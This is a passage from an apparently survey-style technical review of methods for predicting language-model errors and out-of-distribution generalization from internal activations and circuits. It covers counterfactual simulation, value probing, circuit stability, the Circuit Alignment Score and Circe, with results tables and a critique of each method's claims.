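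$$\Pr(Y \mid V) = \sum_{B} \Pr(Y \mid V, B)\,\Pr(B \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_{B}\big[\Pr(Y \mid V, B)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(Y \mid V, B_i).$$

The second step works because $V$ comes from the test question and $B$ comes from verified questions chosen independently of it. In practice, Huang and colleagues use either the probabilities of the first few output tokens or the share of runs in which the final answer matches the expected one. The second would give question A a score of 4/4 and question B 2/4.

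The expected output depends on what value the variable should have, which Huang and colleagues infer from either the test question or the model's answer to it. Anyone who can work out $L$ and $U$ from the question already knows the correct answer, so the score is label-free at the time of use only if the value is inferred from the model's answer. But this version can miss a mistake that the model represents clearly. If a model places a city in the wrong country, and inserting that country makes the model name it in every verified question, the score will be high.

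### Value probing and correctness probing

Repeated insertions take a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues also test *value probing*, which avoids them by training a simple classifier to read the variable's value, such as whether $L$ is true or false, from the located directions. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If that is 0.98 for "true", the model seems to have computed the check clearly. At 0.55, the activations lie near the boundary between the two values, and the answer is suspect.

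A value probe can learn from correct answers alone, whereas an ordinary correctness probe also needs wrong answers and may pick up any difference between the two, including one that disappears when the questions change. A value probe can still be confident about activations unlike any it was trained on, although Huang and colleagues expected it to be unsure about those too. When a variable has only two values, a linear classifier becomes more certain the farther a point lies from the boundary, so some very unusual activations would get a high score.

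### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues built two shifted versions of each of five tasks. The shifts make the model less accurate but don't change the correct procedure.

| Task | What the model has to do | Located variable | Accuracy | Accuracy after each shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | The two bound checks | 96% | New currency sign 91%, typos 80% |
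| IOI (indirect object identification) | Give the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Position of that name | 98% | Chinese names 83%, rephrased prompt 71% |
| RAVEL | Name the country of a city | Country | 90% | Prompt in another language 86%, different examples 78% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Position of the chosen option | 65% | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on 60%, distracting extra option 55% |
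| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know Harry Potter when shown a passage from the books | Refusal | 97% | Longer passages 96%, rephrased prompt 92% |

Only PriceTag and IOI have a procedure that is well understood from start to finish. In MMLU, the position variable concerns how the model selects an option, not how it solves a problem in algebra or law. In UnlearnHP, an answer counts as wrong if it disobeys the instruction and reveals the book.

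The test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The next table shows AUROCs without a shift and for seven of the ten shifts. For confidence, it shows the best of four variants in each row, and for simulation, the better of two versions. The probe is a correctness probe on the last token of the prompt.

| Setting | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
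| PriceTag | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| IOI | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| RAVEL | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| UnlearnHP | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
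| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Without a distribution shift, no method was clearly best. Under shift, simulation came first in eight of the ten settings, and its lead was largest where the procedure is well understood. In-distribution results are a poor guide to performance under shift. For example, a new currency sign reduced the PriceTag probe's AUROC from 0.955 to 0.627.

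Simulation's advantage over confidence on PriceTag depends on recognising a yes or no in a long answer. When Huang and colleagues scored the first output tokens instead of the final answer, simulation reached only 0.624 with the new currency sign, about the same as confidence.

A further experiment on RAVEL varied the strength of the shift. The prompt contained two example cities from the same country, followed by a city from elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, the best confidence method scored 0.933, and simulation scored 0.932. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence method fell to 0.739, while simulation stayed at 0.931. This is good evidence that simulation is most useful when the model is less accurate, at least on a task where one variable nearly determines the answer.

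Confidence did better on MMLU without a shift and on UnlearnHP with longer passages. Huang and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to how little is known about a mechanism that such varied questions could share. The UnlearnHP result would be hard to use in practice because the better confidence measure depended on the shift. Confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.931 on longer passages but 0.491, no better than guessing, on the rephrased prompt. Confidence in the first tokens scored 0.626 and 0.739, respectively. The two measures were almost equal before the shift, so an operator would have had no good basis for choosing between them.

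Value probing was less reliable than simulation. It reached 0.777 on PriceTag with the new currency sign and 0.870 with typos, both well above confidence's scores, but only 0.611 on IOI with Chinese names.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour, but their own results don't fully support this. On the rephrased IOI prompt, a correctness probe on background variables scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for a correctness probe on the causal variable and 0.650 for confidence. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, 2024) also found that purely observational tools could predict how small transformers behave out of distribution on a balanced-parentheses task.

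### A partial replication on code

The most direct follow-up so far, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), applies both methods to a different problem. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b judged whether programs they had written were correct. Their balanced accuracies were only between 57% and 74%, so a warning about unreliable verdicts would be valuable.

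Nobody has a complete procedure for judging code, so the variable Campos and colleagues locate is the final verdict, yes or no. They insert it into 16 correctly judged examples and measure how consistently the model then gives the same verdict on them. This covers only part of the original idea, because it tests how strongly the model encodes a verdict and not whether it took the right steps to reach one.

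They trained each method on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on another of these languages. The figures are average AUROCs for predicting whether the verdict was right.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
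| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

When the language changed, the causal methods' scores fell much less than the probe's on Qwen3-Coder, but the causal methods had no significant advantage on gpt-oss. The benefit also did not extend reliably to new kinds of programming task. When trained on contest problems and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries, the probe and both causal methods for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.453 and 0.485, worse than guessing.

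Even the successful result is weaker than it looks, because much of the AUROC came from identifying problems on which the model judges programs badly. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of about 0.62 under language shift. The score could help decide which problems need extra testing, but it would help little in picking out the one misjudged program among several attempts at the same problem.

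Value probing was as good as simulation on Qwen3-Coder, although Huang and colleagues had found it worse on most tasks. Using it instead of simulation would reduce the computation the approach needs. Probes on random directions did much worse, scoring 0.48–0.61, so the gain came from the learned directions and not from using fewer numbers.

### When a strong causal effect predicts poorly

Huang and colleagues found that errors were generally easier to predict from representations where a swap changed the answer more reliably. As interchange intervention accuracy rose, so did the AUROC, but this relationship broke down once interchange accuracy approached 1. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly.

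They attribute this to the model computing these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. In PriceTag, for example, swapping the activations that encode the item's price could reliably change the answer. But if the model reads the price correctly every time and goes wrong only when it compares the price with the bounds, a clear representation of the price doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct.

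A successful swap can also mislead researchers about what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues studied a model that judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a variable that seemed to represent the relation between the two words, with an interchange accuracy of 100%. Closer analysis showed that it was a pair of representations, one for each word, so the swap had transferred these rather than the relation between the words.

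Campos and colleagues found an even sharper separation in gpt-oss. In three layers, the swaps worked 91–95% of the time, but value probing reached only 0.52–0.58 under language shift. In two earlier layers, where swaps worked just 54–64% of the time, value probing reached 0.56–0.68. The directions in the later layers controlled the verdict but carried almost no information about whether it was right. This did not happen in Qwen3-Coder, so interchange accuracy alone is not enough to choose which layer to monitor.

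An internal feature can also keep predicting a variable after its effect on the output weakens. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a feature still identified the role of a name perfectly after the prompt was reworded, but removing the feature changed the output less than before.

### What an operator would need

Counterfactual simulation needs no wrong examples to build the score, which is an advantage when errors are rare. Huang and colleagues trained their correctness probes on 2,048 examples, half of them wrong. At PriceTag's 96% accuracy, finding 1,024 wrong answers means checking about 25,600 answers. However, they report locations around the layer with the highest AUROC, and calculating an AUROC also requires wrong answers. A version that never uses wrong answers would have to choose its layers another way, and interchange accuracy is an imperfect substitute for AUROC.

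The harder requirement is knowing the mechanism. Huang and colleagues suggest that automated tools could propose high-level causal models, and that even a partial causal model can help, as one did on MMLU with a distracting option. But a wrong or incomplete causal model will also cause false alarms. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that showing a component can change the output does not show that the model needs it, because other pathways may do the same job. A model that reached the right answer by such a pathway could get a low score.

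Simulation also takes a lot of compute because it multiplies the number of forward passes by the number of verified questions. PriceTag answers take up to 98 tokens in this setup, so checking one variable against 16 verified questions could take about 1,570 passes, compared with 98 for the answer alone. On a 70-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues tested only confidence scores because simulation would have taken too much compute. Value probing avoids these extra passes but requires finding the directions first, which took Campos and colleagues several GPU hours per layer.

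The AUROCs also don't show how to set a threshold. Huang and colleagues calculate them separately for each setting, so a method can rank answers well both before and after a shift even if the shift lowers all its scores. As with loading, a threshold chosen on familiar questions might then flag far too many correct answers after the shift.

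## Predicting how whole models generalize from their circuits

Loading and counterfactual simulation both give a score for each question. Circuits might also support broader predictions of how well a model will do on a whole family of problems, or which of several models will do best on unfamiliar data. These predictions could help someone choose a model before using it.

### Circuit stability in addition

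Anyone who can add should find 4,567,891 + 23 about as easy as 23 + 4,567,891. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun tests whether a language model uses the same circuit for both sums. If a model learns a separate procedure for each length of number, it will fail beyond some length because its capacity is limited. A consistent circuit should therefore be a sign that the model will generalize.

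An ordinary circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out. A *soft circuit* instead gives every connection a number for how much worse the model does without it. For a connection $e$ and a measure of error $L$,

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(M_{-e}(x),\,y) - L(M(x),\,y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ its correct answer, $M$ the model and $M_{-e}$ the model with that connection disabled. If disabling a connection raises the average error from 0.2 to 0.5, the connection scores 0.3. Sun estimates these numbers with a refined form of attribution patching, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations.

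To compare two soft circuits, he ranks all the connections by importance in each and calculates $K$, the rank correlation between the two lists. *Circuit stability* is the average similarity between the soft circuits of two randomly chosen subtasks. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if this average exceeds $\varepsilon$ for every way $S$ of dividing the task that the researcher has chosen to consider:

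$$\inf_{S \in \mathscr{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon .$$

The main experiment uses Gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters and about 79,000 connections. Each number in an addition problem has between one and eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks and 64 soft circuits. When Sun linked subtasks with a similarity of at least 0.6, they fell into roughly five clusters:

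- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of clusters depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and near 1 every subtask is its own cluster. But between 0.50 and 0.53, problems with a longer first number already separate from those with a longer second number, so this division does not depend on choosing 0.6.

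The model also tended to be more accurate when the longer number came first, and for some pairs of lengths, swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20%. Sun takes this as evidence that the model has not fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

The match between circuits and accuracy is suggestive, but he compares a map of clusters with a grid of accuracies and gives no coefficient for how well they agree. He also argues that the circuits confirm that the accuracy gaps are not statistical noise, but the circuits aren't needed for that, because with 1,000 problems per subtask the standard error of a difference between two accuracies is at most about two percentage points. Circuit similarity is symmetric, so it also can't be used to tell which of two subtasks the model does badly.

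Within a cluster, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer. Sun fitted an exponential curve to two of the clusters with an $R^2$ above 0.99. Such a curve would let someone estimate accuracy on untested lengths. But it has three adjustable parameters and each cluster has only eight points, so a close fit is easy to get.

High stability isn't always desirable either, so a researcher has to know which problems a model should treat alike before interpreting the stability score. In expressions such as "not (not True)", parentheses don't change the answer, so a model should process the expression the same way with or without them. Phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, used significantly different circuits, and adding parentheses reduced its accuracy by 40%. If an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer: "not (False and False)" is true, but "(not False) and False"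 is false. A good model should then use different circuits. Phi-1.5 did, and its accuracy held up better.

The definition of a soft circuit uses correct answers through $y$. The addition experiment relies on them less, because $L$ measures how far the model's predictions shift when a connection changes. But if an answer has several tokens, the method supplies the correct earlier tokens before measuring the effect on the next one. It also compares problems with different correct answers. For a test on statements about sport, Sun uses the model's own response instead, so soft circuits can be label-free. But that test divided the statements at random, so it provides little evidence about different kinds of problem.

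### The Circuit Alignment Score

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use circuits to rank image classifiers by how well they will handle a new style of picture. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.) Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They train each model on three styles and measure its accuracy on the fourth. They try to predict that accuracy with the Circuit Alignment Score, which compares the model's circuits across the three training styles.

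To find the circuits, Banerjee and colleagues take a trained network, keep its weights fixed, and insert small trainable modules, mostly in its later layers. They train these modules, then set one unit at a time to zero and measure how much the model's score for the correct class falls. They keep the 30 units per layer with the largest effects and measure how strongly each affects the chosen units in the next layer. This produces a graph for every class in every style. They compare each pair of graphs using a *graph kernel*, which here counts the small tree-shaped patterns the two graphs share and gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

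The table shows invented similarities for three classes in two styles.

| Circuit in photographs | Dog in cartoons | Horse in cartoons | Guitar in cartoons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Guitar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The diagonal shows how well each class keeps its circuit when the style changes, and the other entries show how much different classes resemble each other. With $c$ classes, the score is the average of the $c$ diagonal entries minus the average of the other $c(c-1)$ entries:

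$$\text{CAS} = \frac{0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90}{3} - \frac{0.40 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10}{6} = 0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60 .$$

The score can fall in two ways. In *circuit drift*, a class uses a different circuit in the new style. If the dog–dog similarity dropped from 0.80 to 0.50, the score would be 0.50. In *circuit entanglement*, the circuits of different classes become alike. If both dog–horse similarities rose from 0.40 to 0.70, the score would also be 0.50. Finding out what went wrong therefore requires the whole matrix.

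Banerjee and colleagues calculated the score for 48 models, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three regularization settings. The next table shows the rank correlation between several predictors and accuracy on the new style, for PACS and two larger datasets. CKA, SVCCA and RSA measure how similar two sets of activations are.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
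| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on new images in the training styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The correlation on PACS was also between 0.89 and 0.96 among models with the same training method, so it does not come only from differences between methods. Those differences could still explain some of the overall correlation, because models trained to find features that hold across styles tend to have both higher scores and higher accuracy.

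### What data the score needs

Banerjee and colleagues' method needs no pictures in the new style, labelled or unlabelled. It does need labelled pictures in the training styles, although they describe it as predicting generalization from a model's weights alone. Finding a circuit for "dog" requires pictures labelled as dogs, and the comparison requires them in at least two training styles. With a single style, the method can only compare circuits with themselves, and the correlation falls to between 0.39 and 0.52.

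Ordinary accuracy on the training styles is therefore the most relevant alternative, since it uses the same kind of data and takes much less work. Banerjee and colleagues object that it requires labelled data and write that their score does not, but their own procedure uses labelled data too. The score still has a clear advantage in correlation, but the practical gain may be modest. When they used cartoons as the new style, the best model was among the top five by alignment score and the top seven by ordinary accuracy.

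The published correlations are also somewhat optimistic because, for each dataset, they use the number of units per layer that gave the highest correlation with true accuracy. Choosing the number this way requires labels in the new style. Keeping 30 units on Office-Home, as on PACS, lowers the correlation from 0.82 to 0.78, and keeping 40 on DomainNet lowers it from 0.79 to 0.70. Both lower values are still higher than the correlations for ordinary accuracy.

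### What the theorem proves

Banerjee and colleagues call their score the first "provably consistent" predictor of its kind, but their proof does not show that a higher score means better accuracy. It concerns whether scores from a few styles put models in the same order as scores averaged over all possible styles. For two models, let $m$ be the gap between their overall averages, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gap from style to style, and $M$ the number of styles sampled. Then

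$$\Pr(\text{wrong order}) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}.$$

If $m$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.10, the chance of a wrong order with three styles is at most one third. If $m$ is only 0.05, the bound is 4/3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that the styles are drawn independently at random from all those the model might face, whereas a benchmark contains only a few styles, chosen by its designers.

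Predicting accuracy from scores also requires assuming *monotonicity*, which means that whenever one model is more accurate than another across all styles, its average score is also higher. Banerjee and colleagues test this assumption but do not prove it. The rank correlation of 0.88 supports it as a tendency. If scores and accuracies follow bell curves, that correlation means the scores put about 15% of the 1,128 pairs of models in the wrong order, although some of these errors may come from using so few styles.

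They do prove one special case, that a model with perfect accuracy in every style must have circuits that match across styles. Predicting generalization requires the reverse, that matching circuits lead to good accuracy. The proof also assumes that, for every class and every pair of styles, some image could belong to either style, which is hard to imagine for photographs and sketches.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule

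When two rules both fit the training data, a model's accuracy on new data can also depend on which one it learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires correct nesting, so that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones when reading from left to right. The training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `()))`. The new strings, such as `))((`, had equal numbers in the wrong order, so a model that counts would accept them and one that checks nesting would reject them.

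All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, but they disagreed widely on the unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues looked for a difference in the models' *attention heads*, several of which work in parallel in each layer. In `()))`, for example, closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from the third position on. Some heads consistently gave the third and fourth positions more attention than the first two, and others consistently gave them less. They called a head *hierarchical* if it separated positions this way on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

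Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. The absence of such a head was less informative, because 32% of the models that rejected most of the strings had none.

A simpler explanation might be that certain training settings produce both the heads and the nesting rule. Li and colleagues therefore tested how well different predictors identified the models that followed the rule. They tested first on random splits of the models, then on a combination of depth and weight decay (a form of regularization) that was missing from the fitting data. The figures are AUROCs.

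| Predictor | Random split | New training settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models trained with familiar settings, the settings predicted generalization better than the models' internal signals did. The internal signals were better predictors only when the settings were new, and they were then moderately accurate.

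Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't". Models were more likely to choose the right verb if, on familiar sentences, an early head attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary. This attention predicted the right choice with an AUROC of 0.76.

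### A pattern can predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens. Models with one type of hierarchical head then followed the rule less often, as expected if those heads had helped. But models with a second type, sign-matching heads, followed it more often. Sign-matching heads were common in models that checked nesting, even though they made those models worse at it.

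This result applies to heads that showed the pattern on *unfamiliar* strings. When Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all that a forecast could use, the intervention tended to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to a different pattern on unfamiliar ones. The heads that most clearly work against the rule are therefore not quite the same as the heads used for the forecast.

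The question models support a similar conclusion without this complication. Disabling their predictive heads changed their behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads indicated which rule a model would follow without being needed to apply it. Huang and colleagues found that the features a model uses predicted its errors better than other features did, but features it doesn't use can evidently be informative too.

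The intervention on the parentheses models also reduced accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, despite its large effects on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested these heads only on familiar data would probably have concluded that they hardly mattered.

### Why a forecast for a model is not a warning about an input

The correlations in these studies concern models or groups of problems, but a warning system has to rank individual outputs. Of two models that Banerjee and colleagues tested, one had an alignment score of 0.65 and correctly classified 89.4% of pictures in a new style, while the other had a score of 0.49 and classified 77.8% correctly. Choosing the model with the higher score would avoid 116 errors over 1,000 pictures, but a score for the whole model doesn't identify which pictures it will misclassify.

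The chosen model would still make 106 errors, and the alignment score could not help find them because it is 0.65 for all 1,000 pictures. Any threshold would accept either every answer or none. As a detector of that model's errors, the score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however strong the correlation across models. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a high score is not evidence of "correctness on individual predictions".

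Pooling answers from different models can hide this problem. If both models classified the same 1,000 pictures and their 2,000 answers were evaluated together, the alignment score would have an AUROC of about 0.61. The entire gain over chance would come from knowing which model gave each answer. Evaluations of scores that do vary between inputs should therefore also report results within each model, as de Varda and colleagues do for loading.

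A score for a group of problems is slightly closer to a warning. If a model is bad at adding a two-digit number to a seven-digit one, an operator could withhold all its answers to such problems. But that would withhold the correct answers too. And if the operator already knows the model's accuracy on each group, the circuits add nothing to the decision.

Predicting a model's rule can be more useful, because the rule lets an operator predict how the model will handle particular inputs. If the attention pattern suggests that a model only counts parentheses, an operator can expect it to wrongly accept `))((` and can flag every string for which counting and checking nesting give different answers. But flagging these strings requires knowing both rules, and an operator who can check nesting doesn't need the model to do it.

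### A competition on individual problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes a competition on mathematical reasoning whose task falls between the two levels. (AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems.) Participants must predict whether a model that has solved a particular olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different side lengths for a triangle. Each prediction concerns one model, one problem and one type of alteration, so a single score per model will not be enough. Participants may use weights, activations and output probabilities.

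Štefánik and colleagues propose a test of whether a correct answer came from a method that generalizes, not of whether an answer is correct. The private test set will have 30 problems and at least eight models, for about 240 cases, and they planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026. Their proposal gives results on one model with 8 billion parameters for two baselines, neither of which measures a circuit. A probe on the model's activations was right in up to 58% of cases, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right in up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error are 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so the difference between the two baselines may be due to chance.

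## Scoring a single answer from the model's internal computation

Circe, the method of Miao and colleagues, scores each answer individually, without a paired prompt, reference inputs or a known procedure for the task. The score combines measures of how the attention and feed-forward parts work together and how the activations move through the layers with the model's output confidence.

### Agreement between attention and feed-forward parts

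The first measure starts from the change that attention makes to a layer's feed-forward output. For one token of the answer, let $x_\ell$ be the activations that reach layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ the attention update and $F_\ell$ the feed-forward part. Miao and colleagues run $F_\ell$ with and without the update and take the difference:

$$d_\ell = F_\ell(x_\ell + a_\ell) - F_\ell(x_\ell).$$

Suppose a model has only two activations per token. If a layer's feed-forward output is (0.2, 0.1) without the attention update and (0.8, 0.9) with it, the update changes the output by (0.6, 0.8).

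Averaging the updates and the changes over all tokens of the answer gives one $\bar a_\ell$ and one $\bar d_\ell$ per layer. *Component interaction consistency* is the average cosine between the change in one layer and the attention updates of up to four preceding layers:

$$s_{\text{CIC}} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4}{4},$$

where $c_r$ is the average of $\cos(\bar a_\ell, \bar d_{\ell+r})$ over all pairs of layers that are $r$ apart. A cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the two preceding attention updates in the example were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosines would be 0.6 and 0.8.

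Miao and colleagues prove that if the feed-forward parts are nearly linear over the size of an attention update, the score compares earlier attention updates with later ones after these have passed through the feed-forward part. The proof does not explain why correct answers score higher, which is an empirical finding. Their explanation is that alignment reflects more coherent processing.

They also argue that the score captures an interaction between components, not just similarity between vectors. This follows from the definition, since only the second run of $F_\ell$ isolates the effect of attention. But they don't test a simpler version that uses the ordinary feed-forward output, so we don't know whether the second run makes the score more useful. The number of preceding layers compared hardly matters. For Qwen2-7B, using one instead of four changed the full method's AUROC by at most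 about 0.3 percentage points in any subject.

### The path through the layers

Circe's geometry score comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*. They average the activations over the answer's tokens after each of the $L$ layers, which gives a path $\bar h_0, \bar h_1, \dots, \bar h_L$ from the input to the output. The score rises with the distance covered and falls with the amount of turning, each relative to the direct move from start to end:

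$$s_{\text{RG}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{\lVert \bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert \bar h_L-\bar h_0\rVert} - \frac{\angle(\bar h_\ell,\bar h_{\ell+1})}{\angle(\bar h_0,\bar h_L)}\right).$$

The angles are those seen from the origin. The table shows three invented two-step paths from (1, 0) to (2, 2).

| Middle point | Relative distance | Relative turning | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
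| (1.5, 1), on the straight line | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (3, 1), far from the origin | 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| (0.5, −0.5), near the origin | 1.62 | 3.00 | −0.69 |

The two detours are almost equally long, but the one near the origin turns much more. Wang and colleagues found that in Qwen2-7B, correct answers took longer paths with less turning, and the middle states of incorrect answers lay closer to the origin.

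They expected a difference because people who answer correctly tend to think more slowly and deliberately. This analogy doesn't explain much, because every token passes through the same number of layers, so a longer path does not mean more computation. They also write that the distributions for correct and incorrect answers do not overlap. But in tests by Miao and colleagues, the same score on the same model had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.76, which means the distributions overlap a great deal.

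Calculating the score requires no labels, but Wang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers on four benchmarks to decide that distance should raise the score and turning should lower it. They then used all four benchmarks to evaluate the method.

### Where Circe uses labels

The third signal is the likelihood score $1/(1+\text{NLL})$, where NLL is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. Circe maps the two internal scores to between 0 and 1 with

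$$b(z) = \tfrac12\left(1+\frac{z}{1+|z|}\right)$$

and takes a weighted average of all three:

$$s = w_1\, b(s_{\text{CIC}}) + w_2\, b(s_{\text{RG}}) + \frac{w_3}{1+\text{NLL}}.$$

For mathematics, the weights are 0.28 for consistency, 0.65 for geometry and 0.07 for NLL. An answer with a consistency of 0.10, a geometry score of 0.32 and an NLL of 0.25 would score 0.28 × 0.545 + 0.65 × 0.621 + 0.07 × 0.80 = 0.61.

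For each subject, Miao and colleagues tried 5,151 combinations of weights on the development questions and kept the one that beat the strongest baseline most often across 15 comparisons (five models on three metrics). They confirm that these questions have correctness labels, so the method as a whole is not label-free. They use "training-free" to mean only that they train neither the model nor a classifier.

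Circe uses the same weights for all five models, so applying it to a new model may require few labels. The weights chosen on text also worked for a vision–language model on geometry problems with diagrams, where Circe reached an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.659 for the best baseline. Applying it to a new subject is harder because the chosen weights differ so much between subjects.

Other single-answer scores use labels in a similar way. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) counts how many independent directions account for most of the variation in a text's activations, and treats a high count as a sign of false or unsupported claims. It trains no classifier, but it uses labelled validation data to choose the layer, the cut-off for counting a direction and the decision threshold.

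### How well Circe ranks answers

Miao and colleagues tested Circe on five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using six benchmarks in four subjects. They compared it with twelve baselines. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the models.

| Subject | Circe | Best baseline | Weights on consistency, geometry and likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.774 | 0.701 (Chain-of-Embedding) | 0.28, 0.65, 0.07 |
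| Reasoning | 0.699 | 0.668 (Chain-of-Embedding) | 0.07, 0.88, 0.05 |
| Knowledge | 0.659 | 0.608 (entropy over several sampled answers) | 0.76, 0.03, 0.21 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.699 | 0.645 (Chain-of-Embedding) | 0.31, 0.63, 0.06 |

Circe's largest improvement over the best baseline was in mathematics, where it scored 77.43% against 70.06%. It had the highest AUROC in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. It added 0.67 seconds to the 3.69 seconds that Llama-3-8B took to answer a typical GSM8K question (a grade-school word problem), much less than generating several more answers would add.

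These rankings would still leave many errors in practice. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers, Circe also accepts 64% of the wrong ones in mathematics, 78% in reasoning and 86% in knowledge. If half of a model's answers were wrong, this threshold would accept 80% of its answers in mathematics, and about 40% of those would be wrong. On knowledge questions, it would accept 90% of the answers, and 47% of those would be wrong.

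To find out what each signal contributes, Miao and colleagues removed them in turn. These AUROCs are averages over all models and benchmarks.

| Signals used | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | 0.659 |
| Geometry | 0.662 |
| Likelihood | 0.595 |
| Consistency and geometry | 0.689 |
| Consistency and likelihood | 0.692 |
| Geometry and likelihood | 0.697 |
| All three | 0.718 |

The consistency term alone performs about as well as the older geometry score. Adding it to the other two signals raises the AUROC by 0.021 on average (0.006 to 0.032 for individual models). Miao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences. They also don't say whether they chose new weights after removing a signal. If they didn't, the reduced versions may score lower than they could have.

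Removing likelihood lowers the AUROC most, although its weight never exceeds 0.21. The weights are therefore a poor guide to importance, because a signal that varies widely between answers can have a large effect even with a small weight.

### Attribution graphs of reasoning steps

Circe reduces an answer's computation to three numbers. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) keep far more of the computation's structure and use labels to learn which parts accompany mistakes. They score single steps of a written solution, such as "5 + 9 = 14", in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

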